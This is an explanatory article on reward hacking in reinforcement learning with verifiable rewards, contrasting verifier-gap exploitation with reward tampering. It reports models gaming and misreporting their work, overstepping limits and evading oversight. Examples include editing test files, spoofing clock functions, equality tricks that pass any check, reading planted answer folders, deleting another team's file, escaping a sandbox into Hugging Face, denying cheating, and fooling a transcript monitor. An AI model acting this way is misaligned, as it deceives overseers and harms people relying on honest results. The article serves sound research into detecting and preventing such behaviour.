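# Reward hacking through verifier gaps, and how it differs from reward tampering

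## How a verifier turns an answer into a reward

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns high reward but fails the task its designers had in mind. It arises in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards the kinds of attempt that scored well. A system can get undeserved reward by interfering with the process that computes it, which is called reward tampering. It can also give a wrong answer that the process, working exactly as built, cannot reject because the checking program doesn't enforce some requirement of the task. This missing check is a verifier gap, and using it to earn reward is gap exploitation. Both behaviors raise the score without completing the task, but they leave different traces, and a method that catches tampering can miss gap exploitation entirely.

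### The training loop

A language model samples each piece of its text from probabilities it computes, so it will usually give several different answers if asked the same question sixteen times. Reinforcement learning makes use of this variety, but it needs a way to score the answers. For some years the usual scorer was a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) replaced the reward model with a checking function, or verifier, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier is a program, or sometimes another language model, that examines an answer and returns a reward, usually 1 or 0.

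Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is known to be 5,050. The model writes sixteen answers, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer that ends in 5,050 and 0 to the rest. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, which is how *ReSyn* (2026) describes the general scheme. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero this way, using sixteen answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

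DeepSeek-AI used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each answer i an "advantage" by comparing its reward r_i with the rewards of the other answers sampled for the same question.

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the update pushes the answer's probability up or down according to that number. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers earn a 1. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If a single answer earns the reward, its advantage is about +3.9. If all sixteen succeed, or none do, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

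The formula contains only rewards, with no term for whether an answer was right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If the only answer accepted on a hard question is wrong, it gets the same large boost as a right one would. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the quantity that training maximises as the probability of acceptance, averaged over prompts and sampled answers.

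### Three verifiers at work

**Matching a final answer.** In mathematics, the model typically has to put its result in a marked box, and a program extracts the contents, tidies up the notation and compares them with the stored answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used checkers on correct answers rewritten in ways that cannot change their meaning. The share each checker accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Many of the rejections came from trivial changes, such as a full stop added after the expression. One checker also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. Real models do not produce Xin's variants in equal proportions, so these figures show how brittle the checkers are, not the error rate of any training run.

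*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of the correct answers that models wrote. For example, a checker can reject "180 minutes" when the stored answer is "3 hours". More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct.

The usual verifier for software is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code and check whether it behaves as it should. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks drawn from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task gives the model a codebase and a description of a bug, but keeps the tests hidden. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, while others already pass and must still pass afterwards. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

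Before a task enters such a collection, its compilers confirm that a reference repair passes the tests and that the unrepaired code does not, so a model can earn the reward. But the tests may still reject correct repairs or accept wrong ones, and in SWE-Gym they do both. Zhang and colleagues had two language models look for suspect tests and patches, and counted an error only if running code reproduced it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, at least one test rejected a correct repair. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed on the tasks they kept, 26.1% were wrong. One wrong patch, for the Python data library pandas, passed every original test but ignored an option called "into".

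A verifier can also reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that asked for diagrams that show Python type hints. The tests tried to import a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other function name would fail. OpenAI's reviewers found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of 138 problems. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because these were all problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently.

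**Asking a language model.** Many questions have no short answer to match. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su et al., 2025) used a language model as the verifier to extend RLVR to subjects where the reference answer is free-form prose. In the usual setup, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025), the judge reads the question, the model's response and a reference answer, then outputs yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Judges handle answers like "180 minutes" far better than string rules do. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open model, reports that model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average for science and mathematics tasks. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points by sending a judge only the answers that the rules had rejected. However, judges can also approve responses that contain no answer.

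### The intended task and what the verifier checks

All of these verifiers check something narrower than the intended task, which is what their designers want done. In a coding task, the designers want the fault fixed and nothing else broken, but the verifier only runs a particular list of tests. The test results are a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for another. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent, partly because people often cannot spell out what they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

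*VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of verifiers written by language models, illustrates the gap with a task that required changing the location in a user's profile and leaving the name and email address unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a verifier that checked the new location but did not adequately check the other fields, and it accepted 12 of 18 wrong results. Kimi K3's verifier also checked the preserved fields and accepted two. GPT-5.6-sol's verifier failed to parse the profile and rejected all six correct results.

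An answer can fulfil or fail the intended task, and the verifier can accept or reject it, which makes four outcomes.

| The answer | Verifier accepts (reward 1) | Verifier rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| fulfils the intended task | True positive: training favours a right answer | False negative: training disfavours a right answer |
| fails the intended task | False positive, or accepted error: training favours a wrong answer | True negative: training disfavours a wrong answer |

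Whether a rewarded answer is a true or a false positive depends on what the designers decide they want. DeepSeek-AI rewarded only the final answer, plus a bonus for keeping to the required format, and placed no conditions on the reasoning. If the designers want only a correct number, a model that reaches 5,050 through two mistakes that cancel out has produced a true positive. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same response, scored by the same verifier, is a false positive if the designers wanted valid reasoning.

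A false negative mostly deprives the model of a chance to learn, whereas a false positive teaches it the wrong thing. If a test rejects every reasonable repair, all the answers in the group score 0, so their advantages are zero and the task looks hard when it is broken. In a sample of SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that the tests reject correct repairs in 74% of the tasks their base model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Verifiers also differ in which error they make more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker on a standard set of mathematics problems produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model doing the same job produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

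These errors are systematic, so they don't average out as random noise would. The test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) accept the same wrong programs every time, so a model that happens on one can keep submitting it. Across the studies they surveyed, Gupta and Joshi found that the harm from an error depended less on how often it occurred than on whether the model could find and reproduce it.

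### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare policies, a policy being a rule that fixes how a system behaves in each situation; for a language model, it amounts to the probabilities of its possible answers to each prompt. Write J_proxy(π) for the proxy reward that policy π earns on average and J_true(π) for the true reward, the one that reflects what the designers want. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ among those under consideration such that

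J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen instead earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom and forgets only the kitchen, no switch raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, at least when the robot only chooses which rooms to clean.

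Moya and colleagues apply the definition to RLVR by treating acceptance by the verifier as the proxy reward and correctness as the true reward. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the verifier also accepts 5 of its wrong answers. Its average reward is 0.65. After more training, it answers 40 correctly and the verifier accepts 50 wrong answers. Its average reward has risen to 0.90, but the fraction of correct answers has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40.

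This strict definition asks whether any such pair of policies exists, not whether training will ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the comparison covers every policy, including those that act partly at random, almost every pair of rewards is hackable, except for trivial cases such as a constant reward. Calling a verifier hackable in this sense is therefore not much of a criticism. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead sets a threshold for the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that is best by the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The two definitions can disagree. A model might start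 at 30 correct answers in 100, reach 60, then fall to 40 while its reward keeps rising. The rewards are then hackable by Skalse's definition. But if 40 is where optimising the proxy leads, the model still ends above its starting point, so this does not count as hacking by Laidlaw's. Skalse's definition seems more useful to a developer who has seen the model lose those 20 correct answers.

The terminology is unsettled. The NeurIPS conference lists the Skalse paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines an older term, specification gaming, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face.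 The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face as specified but left nothing on top of the blue block.

Krakovna and colleagues list reward tampering as a further challenge within specification gaming, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues also find the line between tampering and other hacking "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise the tampering itself. In ordinary cases the line is easy to draw. Tampering is like a pupil changing a 4 to a 9 in the mark book. The teacher marked the work properly, but the record no longer shows the mark the teacher gave. Other reward hacking is like a pupil copying a classmate's homework, an example Krakovna and colleagues use. The answers may all be right, but the purpose of the homework was for the pupil to learn the material. The teacher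 sees only the page, cannot tell it from honest work, and gives it a 9. Checking the mark book against the teacher's memory will reveal the altered 4 but not the copied homework, because the teacher did give that 9.

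## Reward tampering and how it is detected

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, revised from a 2019 paper) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process. This process consists of the reward function as implemented (usually a program on a nearby computer), the mechanism that collects its input, and any channel through which people update the function. The paper excludes cases like the copied homework, which do not influence this process, and calls them gaming the reward function.

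*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, which includes exploiting verifier gaps. For reward tampering, the paper lists four places where an agent might interfere: the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observation that the model scores, the code that implements the model, and the machine register that holds the result.

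Reward gaming and reward tampering have different remedies. In principle, a better reward model fixes gaming. For example, if a test suite overlooks an option, someone can write a test for it. But a more accurate reward model doesn't help against an agent that bypasses or rewrites it. For tampering, Leike and colleagues suggested strengthening the software and hardware instead. They were much less confident that anyone could fix gaming in practice, and called this possibly the greatest weakness of their research programme.

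### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues explain tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each time step the agent receives

R = w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. In the version that allows tampering with the reward function, the designers have mistakenly reversed the initial weights. When the agent visits the tile that represents the user, the weights change to their intended values. Each weight also has its own tile, which flips the weight between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it.

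Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. An agent that visits the user and then pushes the diamond into the goal area earns 1 per step. An agent that avoids the user and pushes in both rocks earns 2. The highest-reward policy is to flip the diamond weight, so that both weights are +1, and push in everything for a reward of 3. Under the intended weights, that outcome is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

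Avoiding the user counts as tampering here, just as flipping a weight does. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function in terms of the conditions under which the designers expect the implemented function to match the intended one. An agent tampers when its influence makes one of these conditions fail. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the weight tiles. A bare description of the grid doesn't mark any tiles as a reward function, so an observer who doesn't know the designers' assumptions can't tell tampering from ordinary play. The same holds for code. Rewriting a test file is tampering if the developer asked the model to fix the program, but not if the developer asked it to fix the tests.

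The other form is tampering with the reward function's input. In this version of the grid, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. A special tile lets the agent add fake diamonds to the view. The agent earns the most by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function's weights and arithmetic are still correct, but its input is false. Some changes to the input are legitimate, such as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something new, so Everitt and colleagues count only changes that take the relationship between the world and the observation outside its intended range. They also class input tampering as a variety of gaming, which makes it a border case between gaming and tampering.

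They mainly aimed to design agents with no reason to tamper. In one design, the agent judges every future it considers by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the weights to inflate later scores. If such an agent takes into account that new weights would change its behaviour, it avoids both the user and the weight tiles and keeps collecting rocks, which protects an incorrect reward function. If it ignores that effect, it lets the user correct the weights and collects diamonds.

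These results concern agents that choose actions for their consequences. A language model trained with GRPO can learn to tamper without planning to, because the update reinforces any answer that happens to alter the checker and earn a reward of 1.

### What language models have done

In 2018, Leike and colleagues described the existing examples of tampering as somewhat contrived. One was a bug in Super Mario World that lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game, and so in theory give themselves a higher score. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still thought that most agents weren't capable of serious tampering.

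Language models that write and run code can tamper with their rewards. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on simple tasks that were easy to game and found that they went on to cheat in more complex ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts that these models sometimes modified both their reward function and their training code to score highly and avoid detection.

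In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. In one case, OpenAI's o3 tricked the scoring code by replacing the function that programs use to read the time. METR later found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs, or 2.3%, as cited in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). That figure covers every kind of reward hacking, so the share that involved tampering could be lower.

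Production systems like these are hard to study because outsiders can't retrain the models and often can't be certain whether a solution is right. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small setting that avoids both problems. The model must combine a given set of numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its expression in solution.py, which also holds the numbers and the target, and test.py checks the expression. The model can edit both files.

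A model that can't find 3 × 5 + 7 can therefore submit 3 + 5 + 7 and change the target to 15, or edit test.py to return True for any expression. Either edit gives a training reward of 1. Khalifa and colleagues also compute a true reward, not used in training, by checking the expression against the original numbers and target. They call an answer a hack when the training reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Because the unedited checker enforces every rule of the puzzle, a model can get this result only by editing a file, so every hack in this setting is tampering and none exploits a verifier gap.

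Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning, and only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle. More models cheated when the researchers first trained them to imitate worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The researchers had kept all 15,599 solutions that passed test.py, but about 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally altered the checker when it couldn't solve a puzzle. After this imitation training, several models that hadn't cheated before began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96.3%, while Llama3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, stayed near zero.

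The examples appear to have taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a particular way to cheat, as well as the tendency to do so. Whenever it cheated, it changed test.py. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle's target instead. This is closer to the fake diamonds, because the checking code runs as written but on false information about the puzzle. As cheating spread, some models abandoned correct solutions they had previously been able to find.

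*Right in the Right Way* (2026) separately trained a model on this puzzle with only the exploitable reward, and that model also stopped doing the arithmetic and edited test.py. Khalifa and colleagues prevented the habit by first removing every example of cheating from the imitation data. Hacking then stayed near zero through the same reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried.

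### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the newest broad measurement, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, reports scores of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

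Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but it did not alter a scorer. Because the definition covers more than tampering, the published cheating rates are an upper limit on how often the models tampered in these scenarios. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that limit is too high to be informative.

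In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often five models tried to get round the rules of cybersecurity tasks, whether or not they succeeded. Each task required the model to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news article. The rates for the others were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. Most of this would not change how the runs were scored, since a correct string matches the stored one even if the model copied it from a website.

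*EvilGenie* provides the most direct count of tampering in the narrow sense. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard programming-contest problems and gave each agent a folder containing the problem, the agent's solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them, all of which the agent could edit. On the 145 problems with fair tests, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never modified a test file, and Google's Gemini CLI did so once. These agents used 2025 models. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on *EvilGenie* for *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, and they hacked at most 2% of the tasks by any method. Models that can solve a contest problem seem to rarely edit its test files. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so this result may not hold for long tasks in large codebases.

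### Isolating the grader, comparing files and rescoring

The simplest defence is to prevent the model from editing the grader, or even from reading it. Zhong and colleagues tried this on software-repair tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to near zero, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. When the models could read the tests but not change them, performance on the unaltered tasks recovered. Read-only access worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests.

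Read-only permissions on the test files did not stop other tricks. One test for the web framework Django required a single value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the value in a new class and defined equality so that the value equaled any string. This doesn't require changing the test file, because the test relies on the submitted code's definition of equality.

Isolation also depends on how well the test environment is contained. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In AISI's tests, a faulty setup made one task impossible, and a model that kept trying wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert. Everitt and colleagues had already doubted that isolating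 or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents grew more capable.

Where a model needs write access, a program can copy the grading files before the run and compare them afterwards. In Countdown-Code this catches every hack, since each one requires an edit to test.py or to the puzzle in solution.py. The check doesn't require knowing the right answer. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using this comparison during training to apply a penalty p, so that a flagged answer earns 1 − p. With p = 0.75, a flagged answer earns 0.25, which is more than an honest failure earns but much less than an honest solution. Penalties brought the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20%, and its true reward kept improving. Telling the model not to modify the tests suppressed cheating faster but did far more damage to the true reward, which fell to zero under the stricter wording.

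A changed file doesn't prove that the reward was undeserved. On 3.4% of the fair problems in *EvilGenie*, Gemini CLI deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues attributed the deletions to training that had taught the model to clean up its own test files. Comparing files can also miss tampering that changes none of the files being compared. When o3 replaced the clock function, it changed a program's behaviour while the program ran, which can be done without changing the grader's files.

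The next step is to rescore the answer by running the original grader, in a fresh environment, on only what the model was supposed to submit. In the puzzle with 3, 5 and 7, a model that submits 3 + 5 + 7 and rewrites test.py gets a 1 from its own copy and a 0 from a clean one. Another model might submit 3 × 5 + 7 and then delete test.py. A file comparison flags both models, but the second model's answer passes rescoring because it solves the puzzle. Gabor and colleagues found a real case in which Gemini edited the test script and removed its time limit. They classed this as reward hacking, although Gemini's solution also passed the original script.

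Rescoring with a clean copy of the grader has two weaknesses. First, the copy still has to run the submitted code, so code that attacks the grader from within will attack the copy too. GPT-5's string that equals everything, for example, would pass again. A grader is safer if it runs the submission in a separate process and compares only the text it prints. Second, if the original grader doesn't check a requirement, the copy won't either, and running the submission separately doesn't fix this. The incorrect pandas patch that ignored the "into" option would still pass. Rescoring can only detect a difference between the grader that ran and the one the designers built, and gap exploitation doesn't create one.

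### Planting an exploit

Evaluators can also plant bait in a task and record which agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced the method with text-based games, and Roth and colleagues applied it to Terminal Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They added a folder named "admin" to each task, as if someone had left it there by accident. The folder holds the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining the files. A monitoring program logs every attempt to read or write them as it happens, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent opened the folder.

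Roth and colleagues ran five models on all 89 tasks under five sets of instructions, from no warning to an explicit order not to read the folder. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened the solution or the tests.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking vulnerabilities" | "There may be an information leak" | "Do not access solution or test files" | "Don't read admin/" |
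|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The column headings shorten the instructions. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic condition, because a developer can always ask a model not to cheat but can't name a weakness nobody has found yet. Even with that warning, four of the models opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs, and Gemini opened them more often than it did with no warning. Agents cheated more on harder tasks, and half of the agents that cheated started within the first quarter of the run.

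Some wordings of the instructions were open to interpretation. GLM-5.2, told not to read the contents of the folder, reasoned that the instruction did not prohibit running the files in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the general warning, concluded that applying the reference solution was valid problem-solving.

The log reliably records which files an agent opened, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent cheated. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them, but the monitor still recorded a hack. Opening a file in one's own working folder is weak evidence of cheating when no instruction forbids it, so the figures in the first column are probably the least informative. Reading a file isn't tampering in Everitt's sense either, because it doesn't change the reward process. The same monitor would also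 detect an agent that wrote to a planted grader.

It detects only cheating that uses the bait, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. An agent that cheats in a way they didn't plant counts as honest. Such unplanted exploits are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models were explicitly told to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of this type, without seeing the graders' code. They found exploits in 22% of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. Roth and colleagues used version 2.1, for which the maintainers had revised 28 tasks. The audit also found several different exploits within the same task, so closing one can leave others open.

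### Setting tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues detect cheating without watching any particular file. They alter the tests of an existing coding task so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, they change one expected value, so if the specification implies that f(2) is 4, the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, they keep the original test and add the contradictory one, so the function must return both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the model that the specification takes priority, that it must not modify the tests, and that it should stop and report a flawed test. An honest model therefore scores zero, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

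ImpossibleBench gives models coding tasks whose tests conflict with the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. Each version of the benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some solutions edited the tests, while others recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it. Some counted how often a function had been called and gave a different answer the second time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods. Only editing the tests is plainly tampering, since a solution that recognises a test leaves the grader intact.

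Instructions made a large difference on the contest problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting problems when the prompt asked it to implement the specification and pass all tests without modifying them. Under the strictest prompt, which said to stop if a test was flawed, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, strict wording only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the models end the task by asking for human intervention helped more, reducing GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%.

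The method detects cheating with certainty, but only in an odd situation. Gabor and colleagues object that many of the recorded cheats consist of correcting a wrong test, which a developer might welcome even though the instructions forbade it. They also found models that hard-coded some answers and still failed the tests, so the pass rate misses those attempts to cheat. The pass rate also predicts little about other forms of cheating. Roth and colleagues gave impossible tasks to four models, all those in their table except Gemini, and each model cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate of the four but opened the planted files most often. A developer would learn little from either number alone about how often a model tampers with graders.

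### Reviewing transcripts

The remaining method is to read the transcript of what the model did. This can catch exploits that nobody planted or foresaw, and distinguish a model that discloses a shortcut from one that conceals it. Because agents produce far more text than people can check, developers usually use another language model to read the transcripts. Impossible tasks are a good test of such monitors because a model can pass them only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

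One missed cheat involved Django's connection to MySQL databases. The task was to stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the value stored under an old name. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and justified this as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, acting as the monitor, accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task required.

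Gabor and colleagues had better results with GPT-5 as a judge of contest solutions. On problems with fair tests, it raised one false alarm and, as far as they know, missed no cheating. But they had only 12 confirmed cases of cheating and didn't review by hand every solution that all the methods had passed. On METR's longer tasks, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. If 2.3% of runs involve cheating, the rate METR found for GPT-5, a monitor with those error rates would raise more than two false alarms for every real case it caught, so people still have to check what it flags.

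Asking the model takes less effort but is unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI asked the five models it tested whether they had broken the rules, most would not admit it. Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose all the cheating either, and AISI staff inspect the runs by hand before the institute publishes a capability score.

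## Verifier gaps: wrong answers that an intact verifier accepts

Rescoring with a clean copy of the verifier can't reveal exploitation of verifier gaps, because the copy accepts the same wrong answers as the original. The important questions are which wrong answers the verifier accepts and whether training makes them more common.

### Correct answers and accepted errors

Moya and colleagues describe the situation with two labels. For a prompt x and an answer y, R(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer, and c(x, y) is 1 if the answer fulfils the intended task. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, which leaves three groups of answers:

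- G, the correct answers (R = 1, c = 1)
- H, the accepted errors, which Moya and colleagues call hacks (R = 1, c = 0)
- N, the rejected answers (R = 0, c = 0)

The set of accepted answers, A, consists of the correct answers the verifier accepts, G, and the wrong answers it accepts, H. A verifier has a gap if H contains any answers, and a model exploits the gap when it earns reward with one of them. These sets stay fixed during training, and only the model's probability of answering from each one changes. Tampering doesn't fit this description, because a model that makes test.py return True gets a reward of 1 for an answer in N, the set that the original checker would have rejected.

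Write p_G and p_H for the probabilities that the model gives a correct answer and an accepted error, averaged over prompts. Then

p = p_G + p_H (acceptance)

q = p_H / p (the hacked share)

The model from the earlier example, with 60 correct answers and 5 accepted errors in 100, has p = 0.65 and q = 5/65, or about 0.08. The RLVR objective depends only on p, so a model with 5 correct answers and 60 accepted errors, which also has p = 0.65, earns the same average reward. Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone is not, in general, enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong.

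Real verifiers reject some correct answers. The growth condition for the hacked share, given below, still holds if G contains only the correct answers that the verifier accepts.

### What the verifier leaves unchecked

Gaps differ in which requirement of the task goes unenforced. Four kinds matter most for reasoning tasks.

| Left unchecked | What the verifier checks | An accepted error |
|---|---|---|
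| Generality | The answer works on the listed cases | A program that passes the tests but fails on inputs they omit |
| The reasoning behind a result | The final answer | The right number from an invalid argument, where the task requires a valid one |
| Irrelevant additions | Whether a judge model approves | A response that wins approval with a phrase that answers nothing |
| The match between the formal statement and the intended one | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | A valid proof of a mistranslated theorem |

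A model can also exploit a verifier that doesn't check for generality by listing every example's label instead of finding the rule behind them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites earlier findings on two of the other gaps: judge models that accept stray symbols or stock opening phrases, and answer checkers that reward a correct result reached by invalid reasoning.

A formal statement can fail to match the original problem. In an extreme case, someone translating a problem into a formal language mistakenly includes the assumption that some whole number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so anything follows from the assumption, and a proof checker will correctly accept a one-line proof that has no bearing on the original problem.

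The kind of gap determines what could close it. More test inputs narrow a gap in generality, but they can't expose a mistranslated theorem. The four kinds don't cover every gap. For example, the mathematics checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 didn't check precision.

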